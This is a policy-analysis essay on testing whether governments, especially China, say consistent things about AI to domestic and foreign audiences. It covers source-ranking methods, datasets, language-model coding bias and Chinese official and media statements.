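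Third countries can notice when a government's messages at home and abroad contradict each other. The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports that many foreign governments now routinely monitor what Chinese people say online about their countries. This makes it harder to keep domestic and foreign audiences separate, but a government that spots a contradiction may still decide that trade or security matters more.

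Finally, saying different things to different audiences may confuse a government's own officials. The argument for the test depends heavily on this effect, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest comes from *Twisted Tongue* (2025), which used a survey experiment in December 2022 to study China's abrupt reversal of its COVID restrictions. *Twisted Tongue* proposes that propaganda becomes less persuasive when it has to present contradictory arguments, and that heavy-handed slogans can give citizens grounds to resist local authorities. If official slogans about safe AI work in the same way, residents or rival agencies might quote them against a local government that wanted to rush ahead. But the contradictory COVID messages reached the same people at different times, whereas officials who hear restraint in a speech to foreigners and urgency in their own instructions can simply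 follow the instructions.

A message to a home audience may also serve purposes other than instruction. Chubb and Wang (2023) point out in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* that propaganda about foreign disputes can mobilize the regime's domestic allies or signal to foreigners. Officials who recognize such a purpose may not change their plans.

### How large the cost has to be

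If a government does lose something by saying different things to different audiences, Quek's experiments with an invented threat of war give some idea of how large the loss would have to be to change an observer's mind. The table gives participants' average rating of how likely the country was to follow through on its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | Free | Low cost | High cost |
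|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Tied hands, the mechanism closest to a public promise, gained less than half a point from the highest possible penalty. Installments gained even less, and the difference between a costless threat and a high-cost one was not statistically significant. Quek suggests that people discount future costs. If so, promises about AI that a government would have to keep for years would be less convincing.

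Quek randomly assigned people to the four mechanisms, so a threat with no cost should have scored about the same for credibility under each, but the scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. A high cost raised credibility by less than that gap under every mechanism except reducible costs, so Quek's description of a signal may have affected its credibility about as much as its cost did.

Reducible costs, which the sender can recover by doing what it said it would, gained the most. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would have reduced American losses if war came. An equivalent for restraint might be equipment for inspecting data centers, which is most useful to a government that later accepts limits. But Yoder argues that such signals are easier to find for threats. Weapons are useful to a state that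 intends to fight, while holding back usually leaves a state more exposed.

### When inconsistency costs almost nothing

Vague wording is the simplest way for governments to avoid the consequences of saying different things to different audiences. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises that found no threats that created a new commitment, because leaders left open when, where and how they would respond. Promises can be just as vague. Xi's call to keep AI under human control, as Xinhua reported it, names no system and sets no limit on training, so a government could compete hard to develop AI and still say that it had kept its word.

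A government can back out of even a clear promise if circumstances change. An experiment that Snyder and Borghard describe found that audience costs fell sharply when a president could cite new information that made backing down prudent. New information about AI arrives constantly, and a government could use a rival's latest model as an excuse to abandon almost any promise to go slowly.

How far a statement commits a leader also depends on who makes it. When a scholar or retired general proposes a limit on AI, the leader has promised nothing and can disown the idea later. The leader's own pledge is stronger, but Fearon noted in 1997 that long-term commitments are tied less firmly to the leader who makes them, because leaders and circumstances change. Somebody else may be in office by the time a ten-year promise fails.

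People also can't punish a contradiction they haven't noticed. Most voters may miss a sentence about AI in a long summit statement, and if they do, a president can drop it quietly. Weeks argues that regime insiders would find out about a broken threat even without a free press, so in China public inattention would protect a leader from protesters but not from senior colleagues.

Those colleagues may not object, however. Snyder and Borghard suggest that an audience may see a bluff as a smart tactic with little downside, and party officials could take the same view of reassurances to Washington. Officials who expect double talk will also know which message is meant for them, and the contradiction will neither anger nor confuse them.

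## How to compare what a government says at home and abroad

Governments publish so much about AI that an observer looking for either a contradiction or a match between their messages at home and abroad will probably find it. The observer should therefore set the rules for choosing texts before reading them. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Choose one claim that could turn out to be false. "We support safe AI" fits almost any conduct. "Companies may not release a powerful model until it passes a government safety test" names an actor, an action and a condition, so two texts can clearly agree or disagree about it.

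2. Pair texts by date and topic. A speech from 2023 and a plan from 2026 may differ only because the policy changed. Texts a few weeks apart are better, and two accounts of one event, such as a summit, are better still.

3. Identify the intended audience from the occasion, the outlet and the people in the room. A Chinese diplomat who speaks Chinese at the United Nations is still addressing foreigners.

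4. Rank each text by authority, and compare texts of similar rank.

5. Record what kind of difference there is, and which message is more restrained.

6. Do the same for the same speakers on unrelated subjects. Governments talk to foreigners differently about almost everything, so only the extra difference on AI counts.

### Which Chinese texts speak for the leadership

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gives an example of journalists using the most available source instead of the most authoritative one. After President-elect Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president in 2016, a Guardian headline reported that Chinese state media wanted Beijing to plan to take Taiwan by force. The headline was based on an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market commercial newspaper. The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper,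 but does not speak for it.

The standard way to rank Chinese sources comes largely from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) studied how Beijing warned its adversaries before using force, and ranked statements by the position of whoever issued them.

| Rank | Leaders | Government statements | People's Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Statement by the Chinese government | Editorial |
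| Second | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | "Commentator" article |
| Third | Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Statement by the ministry's spokesman | "Observer" article |
| Lowest | Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a ministry press briefing | Other quasi-authoritative commentary |

Editorials and commentator articles in the People's Daily are authoritative because they represent the views of the party's Central Committee. Most of the paper's other articles do not, and neither do commentaries by the Xinhua news agency, unless Xinhua is passing on a statement it labels as authorized. Leaders' words are authoritative wherever they appear, but Godwin and Miller advise caution with versions in foreign media because Chinese officials have not checked the wording or translation.

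This ranking was made for military crises, so it leaves out the plans and party decisions that matter most for AI. By the ranking's own logic, a Central Committee decision should outrank an editorial whose authority comes from the committee. A ranking for AI would therefore start with party decisions, followed by leaders' speeches in order of office, official People's Daily commentaries, and finally ordinary commentary by scholars and journalists.

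The authority of pseudonymous articles is harder to judge. "Zhong Sheng", a frequent byline in the People's Daily, sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the center" in Chinese. Michael Swaine, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, at first treated these articles as quasi-authoritative. According to The China Project, he called them "at best" a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source in a later paper, though probably more important than an ordinary academic's article.

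Comparing sources with different levels of authority can make a government seem to contradict itself when it doesn't. In *Chinese Views on Global Governance Since 2008–9*, Swaine sorted Chinese writing on the international order into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative sources. Senior officials wanted to reform the order without overturning it. Quasi-authoritative commentaries under the byline Zhong Sheng took the same position but attacked the United States more sharply. Among scholars and journalists, one came close to calling for China to overturn the Western-dominated system eventually, while others criticized Beijing for being too passive or too rigid about sovereignty. An observer who compared a leader's speech abroad with the most radical of these articles could mistake a disagreement between two people for a difference between what the government says at home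 and abroad.

Low-ranking texts can still be useful. Weiss told The China Project that early commentary reveals domestic pressure on the government, though only pressure that the government allows. If censors later delete an article, it went too far. The number of articles means little, because many outlets may be under orders to run the same text. A leaked order from January 2017 reportedly told Chinese media to use only Xinhua's copy for news about relations with the United States. Such leaks are hard to authenticate, but if this one was real, matching articles on that subject were copies of a single statement.

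### The rule that inside and outside are different

Chinese officials have long worked on the principle that "inside and outside are different" (*neiwai youbie*). *Treat Insiders and Outsiders Differently* (Brady, 2000) describes it as the official line on managing foreigners in China. Leaders publicly spoke of "friendship" with foreigners, while internal documents described such phrases as part of a deliberate strategy to control what foreigners did in the country. Most of Brady's Chinese sources were restricted documents that foreigners were not supposed to read.

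In propaganda work the principle also has a more innocent meaning. Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda* explains it as the belief that Chinese and foreign audiences are fundamentally different, and that messages for foreigners must therefore suit their cultures, habits and languages. In 1990 the Central Committee told propagandists to pay closer attention to differences between countries. An official who cuts party slogans from a speech in Geneva may just be following this advice.

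Under either meaning, Chinese messages at home and abroad will differ even when the government has nothing to hide, so step 6 is needed. The texts on comparison subjects should come from the same years as the AI texts, because the normal difference between messages at home and abroad may be changing. Before the internet, China could keep domestic broadcasts at home and foreign-language publications abroad. In 2013, according to Lyhne-Gold, Xi asked propaganda officials for new concepts that people in China and abroad would both understand.

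News about ethnic minorities would be a poor comparison for AI because the party manages it so closely. Brady (2012) reports in *We Are All Part of the Same Family* that during a crisis in Tibet or Xinjiang, the party's Office for Foreign Propaganda guides domestic coverage as well as issuing statements to foreign media. In the most serious cases, other Chinese outlets must reprint Xinhua word for word. Because one office then shapes both the domestic and foreign messages, they could differ unusually little, which would make a normal difference on AI look suspicious. Several ordinary subjects, such as public health or farm trade, would make a fairer comparison.

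### Who speaks for the United States

The United States also issues official warnings that escalate in steps. Godwin and Miller describe how spokesmen and eventually the president can move from saying that no option is off the table to saying that there may be no option but force. But these steps cover only the executive branch's military threats. On AI, agencies write rules, Congress passes laws and budgets, and companies decide which models to train, and none of them speaks for the others.

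An observer testing sincerity should compare what a president or agency says abroad with what the same president or agency says at home. If a president promises restraint abroad and a senator demands a race at home, they disagree, but neither has been inconsistent. Whether the country will be restrained is a separate question that depends on who controls the thing promised. A president may sincerely want to limit training runs and fail because Congress won't pass the law.

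What the United States says at home is also hard to separate from what it says abroad, because foreign governments can follow a speech to American voters immediately and their diplomats read English. Congressional testimony, budget requests and instructions to agencies may be better evidence of a distinct home message. Companies should be assessed separately, by comparing what they tell foreign governments with what they tell investors and American officials.

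### Four kinds of gap

The most informative kind of gap is a contradiction, where the two statements cannot both be true. But a restrained government with hawkish voters may contradict itself too, as in Farrell and Gibbons's model. A contradiction is more informative when the domestic statement is an instruction to officials.

Omissions are much more common than contradictions, and how informative they are depends on whether the missing point belonged in the text. A newspaper column about AI in farming need not mention safety tests. But if a minister promises foreigners that companies will test models before release, and the regulation on releasing models does not require those tests, the omission is almost as informative as a contradiction.

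There is a gap in emphasis when a government makes the same points at home and abroad but gives them different weight. A leader might spend ten minutes on AI risks at an international conference and one sentence on them at a factory. Because audiences care about different things, such a gap is weak evidence of insincerity unless it is clearly larger than the gaps on other subjects.

Finally, the wording may change in translation. If a ministry's own English version turns "must" into "should", officials either chose the softer word or made a mistake, and repeated changes in the same direction make a mistake less likely. A journalist's translation or paraphrase isn't evidence about the government. Reports conflict about which kind of regulation Trump rejected in Shenzhen, and the difference can't count as a gap until someone checks the recording. A literal translation may also mislead. Brady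 points out that *xuanchuan*, the Chinese word for propaganda, lacks the English word's negative connotations, at least in party circles, so an official translator who writes "publicity" may convey the meaning more accurately.

### A worked example

Suppose a country's technology minister tells a meeting of foreign ministers in early March, "Our companies will release powerful models only after they pass a government safety test. Safety comes first." Two weeks later, the same minister tells provincial officials, "Companies must bring powerful models into every industry this year. Safety testing must not hold up development." The ministry's English translation of the second speech ends with "Safety testing should go hand in hand with development."

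Both speeches have the same speaker, subject and month, so the pair passes the first four steps. The points below, like the speeches, are invented. They give the most weight to contradictions and the least to emphasis.

| Kind of gap | What the texts contain | Possible points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Both statements could be true if the tests are quick | 0 or 4 | 0 |
| Omission | The speech to officials leaves out that tests come before release | 0 to 2 | 2 |
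| Emphasis | Safety comes first abroad, and rapid adoption comes first at home | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Translation | An order not to let tests cause delay becomes a call for balance | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Total | The foreign message is more restrained | 0 to 9 | 5 |

Suppose the observer scores the same minister on three unrelated subjects from that spring and finds gaps of 1 point for food exports, 2 for shipping and 3 for vaccine research. The average is 2, so the gap on AI is 3 points larger than usual. It is also larger than any of the other three gaps, although three subjects are a small sample.

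If the ministry had sent companies a written order in March requiring a test before release, the omission would no longer count and the AI score would fall to 3, no higher than the score for vaccine research. A search of speeches alone would miss such an order, so the observer should look for regulations and instructions before adding up the points.

### What a very large collection can add

Computers can compare far more pairs of texts than people can by reading them. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released WorldStateMedia, a dataset described in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. It contains 118 million articles in 114 languages from state media in 136 countries, or 58 million after removing repeat copies of the same page. The articles come from collections of web pages that developers use to train language models.

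In one dataset, a country's English articles count as aimed at foreigners and its articles in other languages as aimed at home, except that English-speaking countries' English articles also count as domestic. This shortcut is convenient, but many states also broadcast abroad in languages other than English. The dataset's page counts imply that fewer than half of its Chinese-language articles come from outlets in China. Anyone using those articles for the consistency test would first need to sort the outlets by audience.

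The dataset is less useful for the United States, where private companies own most major news outlets. Its American articles come from the US Agency for Global Media, whose broadcasters include Voice of America, and from other publicly funded outlets. The database that supplies the labels changed the agency's from "independent" to "controlled" in 2025, and Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year. Anyone who took those labels at face value would count years of independent journalism as government messages.

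In their main case study, Li and colleagues used language models to extract facts from 269,001 Russian and Ukrainian articles and grouped the facts by topic. Russia's outlets emphasized different topics in each language. Its English-language outlets covered world news, including the Libyan civil war and Edward Snowden's asylum, while its Russian-language outlets gave more attention to Russian leaders and institutions. But on Crimea, Russian outlets told both audiences much the same story, reporting that about 97% of voters supported joining Russia in the 2014 referendum. Ukrainian outlets told both audiences that Russia's takeover was illegal.

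The study compares Russia with Ukraine, so it does not measure how much each country's message changes between audiences. Still, the Crimea results suggest that a government can give home and foreign audiences very different coverage while keeping its central claim the same. They also show that consistency is weak evidence of truth, since the two countries' accounts are each consistent but cannot both be true.

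In a second experiment, researchers gave four language models state media articles and asked which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, each model's answers varied more between languages if the articles were in English. Governments may write more slanted articles for foreigners, but Li and colleagues note that slant in English text may also influence the models more.

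### Language models as coders

An observer can use a language model to score thousands of texts, but the model may treat the two languages differently and produce a gap that isn't in the governments' statements. In August 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues reported such a difference in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Answers advanced the Chinese government's official narrative 15.98% of the time when the prompts were in Chinese, compared with 5.85% when they were in English.

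Researchers tested nine small models that interpret text and images. Seven were Chinese, including four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, and the other two came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The models described politically sensitive photographs, altered versions of famous images, and people and events named in text. Every model gave more answers in line with the official narrative when the prompt was in Chinese.

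None of the models had to classify or compare government statements, so applying the findings to text coding is an inference, and larger models may behave differently. But if a coding model had the same tendency, using Chinese instructions for the home texts and English instructions for the foreign ones would bias the comparison. The model might accept official wording in Chinese that it would flag as doubtful in English, and so miss a contradiction.

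Step 6 would remove this bias only if it were equally strong on every subject. Yang and colleagues found a different bias that was stronger on sensitive material. Chinese models gave answers in line with the official narrative more often than the other models did, by 12.5 percentage points on sensitive images but only 3.2 points on harmless ones. If AI is a more sensitive subject than farm trade, subtracting the gap on farm trade may leave much of the model's bias in place.

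The study also had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judge whether each answer followed the official narrative, a task much closer to text coding. Three human experts checked 200 answers. When either model flagged an answer, most of the experts usually agreed, but both models missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts flagged. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Keyword searches would not solve the problem, since a method that caught 73% of outright refusals caught only 4.6% of slanted answers.

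An observer who uses a language model should therefore give it the same instructions for both texts, run everything once in each language, and hide which country and audience each text belongs to. People who read both languages should then check a sample that includes many pairs in which the model found no gap, because missed cases were the more common error in Yang and colleagues' check.

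## What China says about AI at home and abroad

China's leaders tell foreign governments that AI must stay under human control, that countries should agree on common rules, and that everyone should share the benefits. These statements are too broad to test. Three narrower claims are easier to compare with what the leadership says at home: that AI could escape human control, that competition between countries over AI is dangerous, and that AI development should slow down. Officials and party publications make the first claim both at home and abroad. They make the second mainly abroad, and apparently do not make the third in either place.

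### What China tells other governments

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, highlighted its call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). The initiative also backed UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI, collected Chinese statements that favor cooperation. In one, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

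At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that if "this reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. Ding offered to help write "robust rules" under the UN. In July 2025 China renewed the call for a shared safety framework in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang urged countries to agree on one as soon as possible.

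A year later Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI gathering. He asked countries to develop AI openly, keep it safe and controllable, use it to help cultures understand each other, and improve global governance. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), an explainer on the speech from China's state broadcaster, reports that 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai just before the conference.

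Other governments can count the training places, but the safety principles are too vague to check in the same way.

### Chinese diplomats at the United Nations

*Framing AI at the UN* (2026), by Dominik Mierzejewski and Martyna Sulima Samujłło of the University of Łódź, sorts passages from 794 speeches by Chinese diplomats in 2024 and 2025 into seven themes. AI accounted for only 3.8% of the coded passages. It appeared in the same passage as one of the other six themes in 412 pairings. The table's last column gives each theme's share of the coded passages outside the AI category, calculated from the study's totals. This is only a rough baseline, since it is based on passages and the other column counts pairings.

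| Theme | Share of AI's pairings | Share of other coded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Governance | 29.4% | 7.9% |
| Security | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Society | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| Economy | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Hegemony and the West | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Chinese diplomats talk about development all the time, so the link between AI and development is less distinctive than it looks. Governance stands out more, with almost four times its usual share when they talk about AI. Security has only about half its usual share, though the UN's debates about wars raise the usual figure.

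The 1.7% for hegemony and the West represents seven pairings, or eight if mentions of the United States are included. But Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote diplomats who attack "small circles" of countries, "decoupling" and the use of AI to maintain hegemony. The count may miss criticism that doesn't name its target, and so may understate how combative the diplomats are.

The diplomats left out surveillance, data governance and the enforcement of rules. A speech about poor countries' access to AI doesn't obviously need to discuss surveillance in China, so that omission is weak evidence of insincerity. Omitting enforcement matters more, because the diplomats were asking for global rules. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that the vagueness is deliberate and lets China win wide support without accepting specific legal duties. They also ask whether China prefers the UN on principle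 or because developing countries, many of them sympathetic, hold so many votes there.

All 794 texts are in Chinese, so their language does not identify their audience. The overseas edition of the People's Daily is also in Chinese, though it is for readers abroad. In July 2026 it published Wang Meihua's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026), an article about students who let AI do their thinking. The concern it expresses about AI is genuine enough, but the article is poor evidence of what people in China hear.

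### State television for foreign viewers

China's international broadcasters have been more openly competitive than its diplomats. In *On the use of pride, hope and fear*, Carolijn van Noort (2022) studied 50 English-language videos from the state broadcaster CGTN. They were the first 50 results of a search for "Artificial Intelligence" on CGTN's YouTube channel one day in March 2021, so they are not a random sample.

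Van Noort found that the videos used hope to present China as catching up with the United States, and pride to present it as an equal or even the leader. They used fear partly to portray Americans as anxious about China's rise. Presenters and guests also discussed the risks of AI, especially lost jobs and threats to privacy, and one program cited Stephen Hawking's warning that powerful AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

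In one video a Chinese researcher said that American interest groups made the United States more cautious, whereas China was "much less constrained in adopting technologies". This is close to telling foreigners that China will not hold back. It would have prepared a viewer for China's plans at home better than the UN speeches alone. But the videos all predate the 2023 initiative, so they can't show whether the broadcaster later changed its tone.

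Chinese domestic coverage of AI in those years seems to have been upbeat. Van Noort cites earlier research finding that Chinese state media often highlighted successes, such as AI that helped families find lost children. In its 2017 AI plan, the government had told officials to use the media to publicize progress. Foreign viewers may therefore have heard more about the risks than Chinese viewers did, but van Noort did not study domestic broadcasts, so the comparison is rough.

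Americans may also misjudge how positive news coverage of AI normally is. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared news stories about AI across world regions and found that North American news stressed caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. The difference was closely tied to the general negativity of North American news. Chinese coverage that seems suspiciously cheerful to an American reader may look ordinary elsewhere.

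### One speech retold for two audiences

State media explained Xi's 2026 conference speech to audiences both at home and abroad, which allows a closer comparison. For readers at home, Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) called AI a new engine of growth and said it should be a "trusted tool" for people. It also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. The state broadcaster's explainer, which also appeared on a party-building website run by the Central Propaganda Department, expanded on Xi's comparison of AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that could run a thousand *li* in a day. It said the horse should run both fast and steadily, with markets and incentives providing the speed and laws and ethics serving as the reins.

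The Global Times published an English feature for foreign readers, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), by Chen Shangwen and Gu Yekai. The feature repeated Xi's opening questions, including how people should live with machines that think, and promised shared benefits and a clear minimum standard of security. It also promoted Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-source model in the world.

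China's messages at home and abroad match well, including in their pride, but this was almost inevitable because Xi was speaking in public to both audiences at once, and the articles explain his words. The match is also weak evidence of restraint. A government racing to develop AI would give up very little by telling officials that AI should run fast and steadily, since that doesn't order anyone to slow down.

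### Party decisions and government plans

Documents that officials have to carry out are better evidence. In July 2024 the Central Committee issued a decision on economic and social policy after its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets such policy once every five years. The official English translation calls for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's 2024 article translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Chinese wording sounds more like a regulator's job than the official English does, so the domestic text is, if anything, firmer.

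The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. It may refer to a model that escapes human control, a model that hackers can break into, or a chatbot that criticizes the party. An official who reads *anquan* may think of all three, while an English reader who sees "AI safety" may think only of the first. This difference can arise without the speaker or the translator lying.

The clause's position helps narrow its meaning. The Central Committee put it in a section on national security, under public safety, alongside disasters, food and drugs, and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the clause concerns large threats to the public, not censorship. The follow-up texts were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the People's Daily called for research on "frontier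 safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. The official headline stressed self-reliance and practical applications, but Xi also told the meeting that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. The legal scholar Zhang Xin quoted those words in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary for the Chinese-language Global Times. According to the official account, Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. The same three measures appeared in the speech to foreign guests in July 2026, more than a year after Xi raised them with the Politburo.

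In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the government's next big plan, the "AI+" Opinions, which aimed to spread AI quickly through six areas, from scientific research to public administration. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), various AI applications were to reach 90% of large parts of the economy within five years. The description of the plan as a strategy for "winning the AI race" is Carnegie's. The plan concerns the use of AI much more than the training of ever more powerful models, so it is strong evidence against restraint in deployment but weaker evidence about restraint in developing frontier models.

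That October the Central Committee included both aims in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It told officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry, and then to strengthen AI governance with better laws, policies, standards and ethical guidelines. The AI+ plan sets a measurable target only for the first instruction, so that one will probably count for more when local officials are considered for promotion.

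In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan found that since 2017 Chinese policy has alternated between prioritizing control and growth, depending on how China's leaders see their technological and economic position. A cautious text from one year may therefore be weak evidence of what the same leaders will want after a breakthrough or a slump.

### Warnings in the party press

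The most alarming domestic text appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, stated that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that AI might develop goals that people did not expect during an "intelligence explosion", and might even threaten human survival.

Jacques Thibodeau (2026) collected reactions to the journal's language on existential risk in *Trump on superintelligence*. Sheehan called it the strongest in so authoritative an outlet, but Thibodeau notes that some people may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The wording is also somewhat uncertain, because some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, the term for an intelligence explosion, as a looser phrase such as "intelligence burst".

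A signed article in a party journal ranks below a Central Committee decision, and this one was about global governance. Qing Yuan used the danger to argue that no country could manage AI alone, and blamed "certain countries" for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, claiming that these had damaged trust and cooperation. The warning thus supports China's diplomatic case against American policy, and it was published three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The article gave party officials arguments for global rules, but it contained no order to delay a Chinese model.

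Qiushi's website published two shorter versions on 27 November. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on human survival. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) gave the remedies: safety limits that nobody may cross, room for companies to experiment, and progress in innovation and risk control at the same time. It proposed that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Starting there would be a strangely slow way to deal with the danger to human survival if the leadership thought it was urgent. It would make more sense if they thought the danger was real but distant, or that Washington would refuse anything more ambitious.

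An observer should count these three texts as one statement. The passage's repetition on the journal's website suggests that the editors were comfortable with it, but doesn't mean that three parts of the government independently reached the same view.

Other domestic publications have expressed both worry and ambition. In August 2026 Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote in a party journal that relations between people and AI would be "complex and dangerous" until people learned to treat each other more humanely. Tang's essay, published in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), suggested that humans learn to live with AI as a partner and critic. The same month, an article in the People's Daily, *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理* (2026), urged China to help govern AI with the generosity and sense of responsibility of an "AI great power".

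*从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay by Zhou Li for a Chinese reading club, was more competitive in tone. Zhou described a fierce contest in which every major country saw AI as a way to seize the "commanding heights" of future development. He listed the benchmark results of Kimi K3 and other Chinese models and said that the gap with the United States was still narrowing. The essay also called for AI to develop safely. These articles suggest that writers in China can discuss both the race and its dangers in public, though none of the articles is an instruction.

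### What commercial media let Chinese readers see

The Chinese government has not kept Western warnings about AI out of the country, though it would have reason to if it wanted to frighten foreigners while keeping its own people calm. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied how mainland Chinese media covered four American essays that predicted superhuman AI within a few years. They included "AI 2027", which imagines a race between the United States and China, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. All four seemed to be freely available in China.

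Of the 61 sources Duff analyzed, 85% took no position on the essays. The two most-covered essays probably each had more than a million readers in Chinese. Most of the coverage came from commercial news sites, popular technology accounts and an online question-and-answer forum. The only state-affiliated coverage Duff found came from The Paper, a state media outlet that picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank that discussed a third.

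Only 43% of the sources that covered the four essays mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four. The figure was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. One financial news site translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph on the party. Duff thinks most of these omissions were self-censorship, and that editors may also have expected readers to care more about technology than geopolitics.

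These Chinese readers learned that AI might escape control, but often didn't learn that the authors saw China as a rival or a danger. As far as Duff could tell, nobody in the leadership wrote or ordered the articles, so they are not a government message. But they show that the censors tolerate talk of catastrophe, and they mean that the leadership would have trouble keeping its foreign warnings from its audience at home.

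Some state-run outlets have passed on such warnings too. On 10 September 2026 the website of the Guangming Daily, a party newspaper, carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig translated it in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

### Comparing the messages theme by theme

The table applies the kinds of gap from the method above to the main themes.

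| Theme | To foreigners | At home | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | AI must always stay under human control | The same, and Qiushi adds a possible threat to human survival | Little or none |
| Competition | Ding calls it reckless, while state media boast about catching up | Officials should seize the commanding heights | Emphasis |
| Self-reliance | Countries should share technology and avoid decoupling | China should rely on itself | Emphasis |
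| Speed of adoption | AI should help poorer countries develop | AI should spread through most of the economy within five years | Emphasis |
| Political security | Diplomats avoid surveillance | AI services must protect the party's political values | Omission |
| American export controls | They are a form of containment | They are a form of containment | None |
| Slowing development | Officials attack the American proposals | Party texts ask for speed and safety together | None |

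What China says about AI competition depends mostly on whether a diplomat is speaking. Ding warned foreign leaders about reckless rivalry, while English-language state media proudly reported China's progress to foreign readers. These messages do not contradict each other, because a government can believe that a race is dangerous and still want to win it. They would be contradictory if Ding had promised that China would stay out of the race.

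The gap on self-reliance is also weak evidence about sincerity. China's diplomats ask other countries not to break up supply chains, while its policymakers, as Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) points out, have strong incentives to build a chip supply chain that doesn't depend on foreigners. A country that has already lost access to the best American chips would want both.

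The omission of political security is more troubling, because it affects what China means when it promises other governments that AI will be safe.

### Whether the safety language is for export

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, warned in 2025 that Western researchers were imagining agreement with China about AI safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed a pledge to test their models. The English version used the phrase "AI safety and security", and some Western experts took it as a sign that Chinese developers shared their fear of catastrophe.

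Colville compared the pledge with a safety standard that China's internet regulator released three months later. Ten of the 17 companies had helped to write the standard. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One of the bodies behind the standard had helped to prepare a set of sample questions in which supporting human rights could count as a threat to state power.

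Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs that preserve Uyghur culture. Two gave no programs, only a statement that the government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. The third listed some but added praise for the government's efforts.

This is good evidence that *anquan* in China often means something foreigners would not call safety. It is weaker evidence that Chinese leaders don't fear losing control of AI, because a regulator can test for both forbidden opinions and dangerous capabilities. Some of the risks on the list match those in international standards. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan agrees that China's first AI rules were about controlling information. But he says regulators have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin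 to set safeguards for AI agents.

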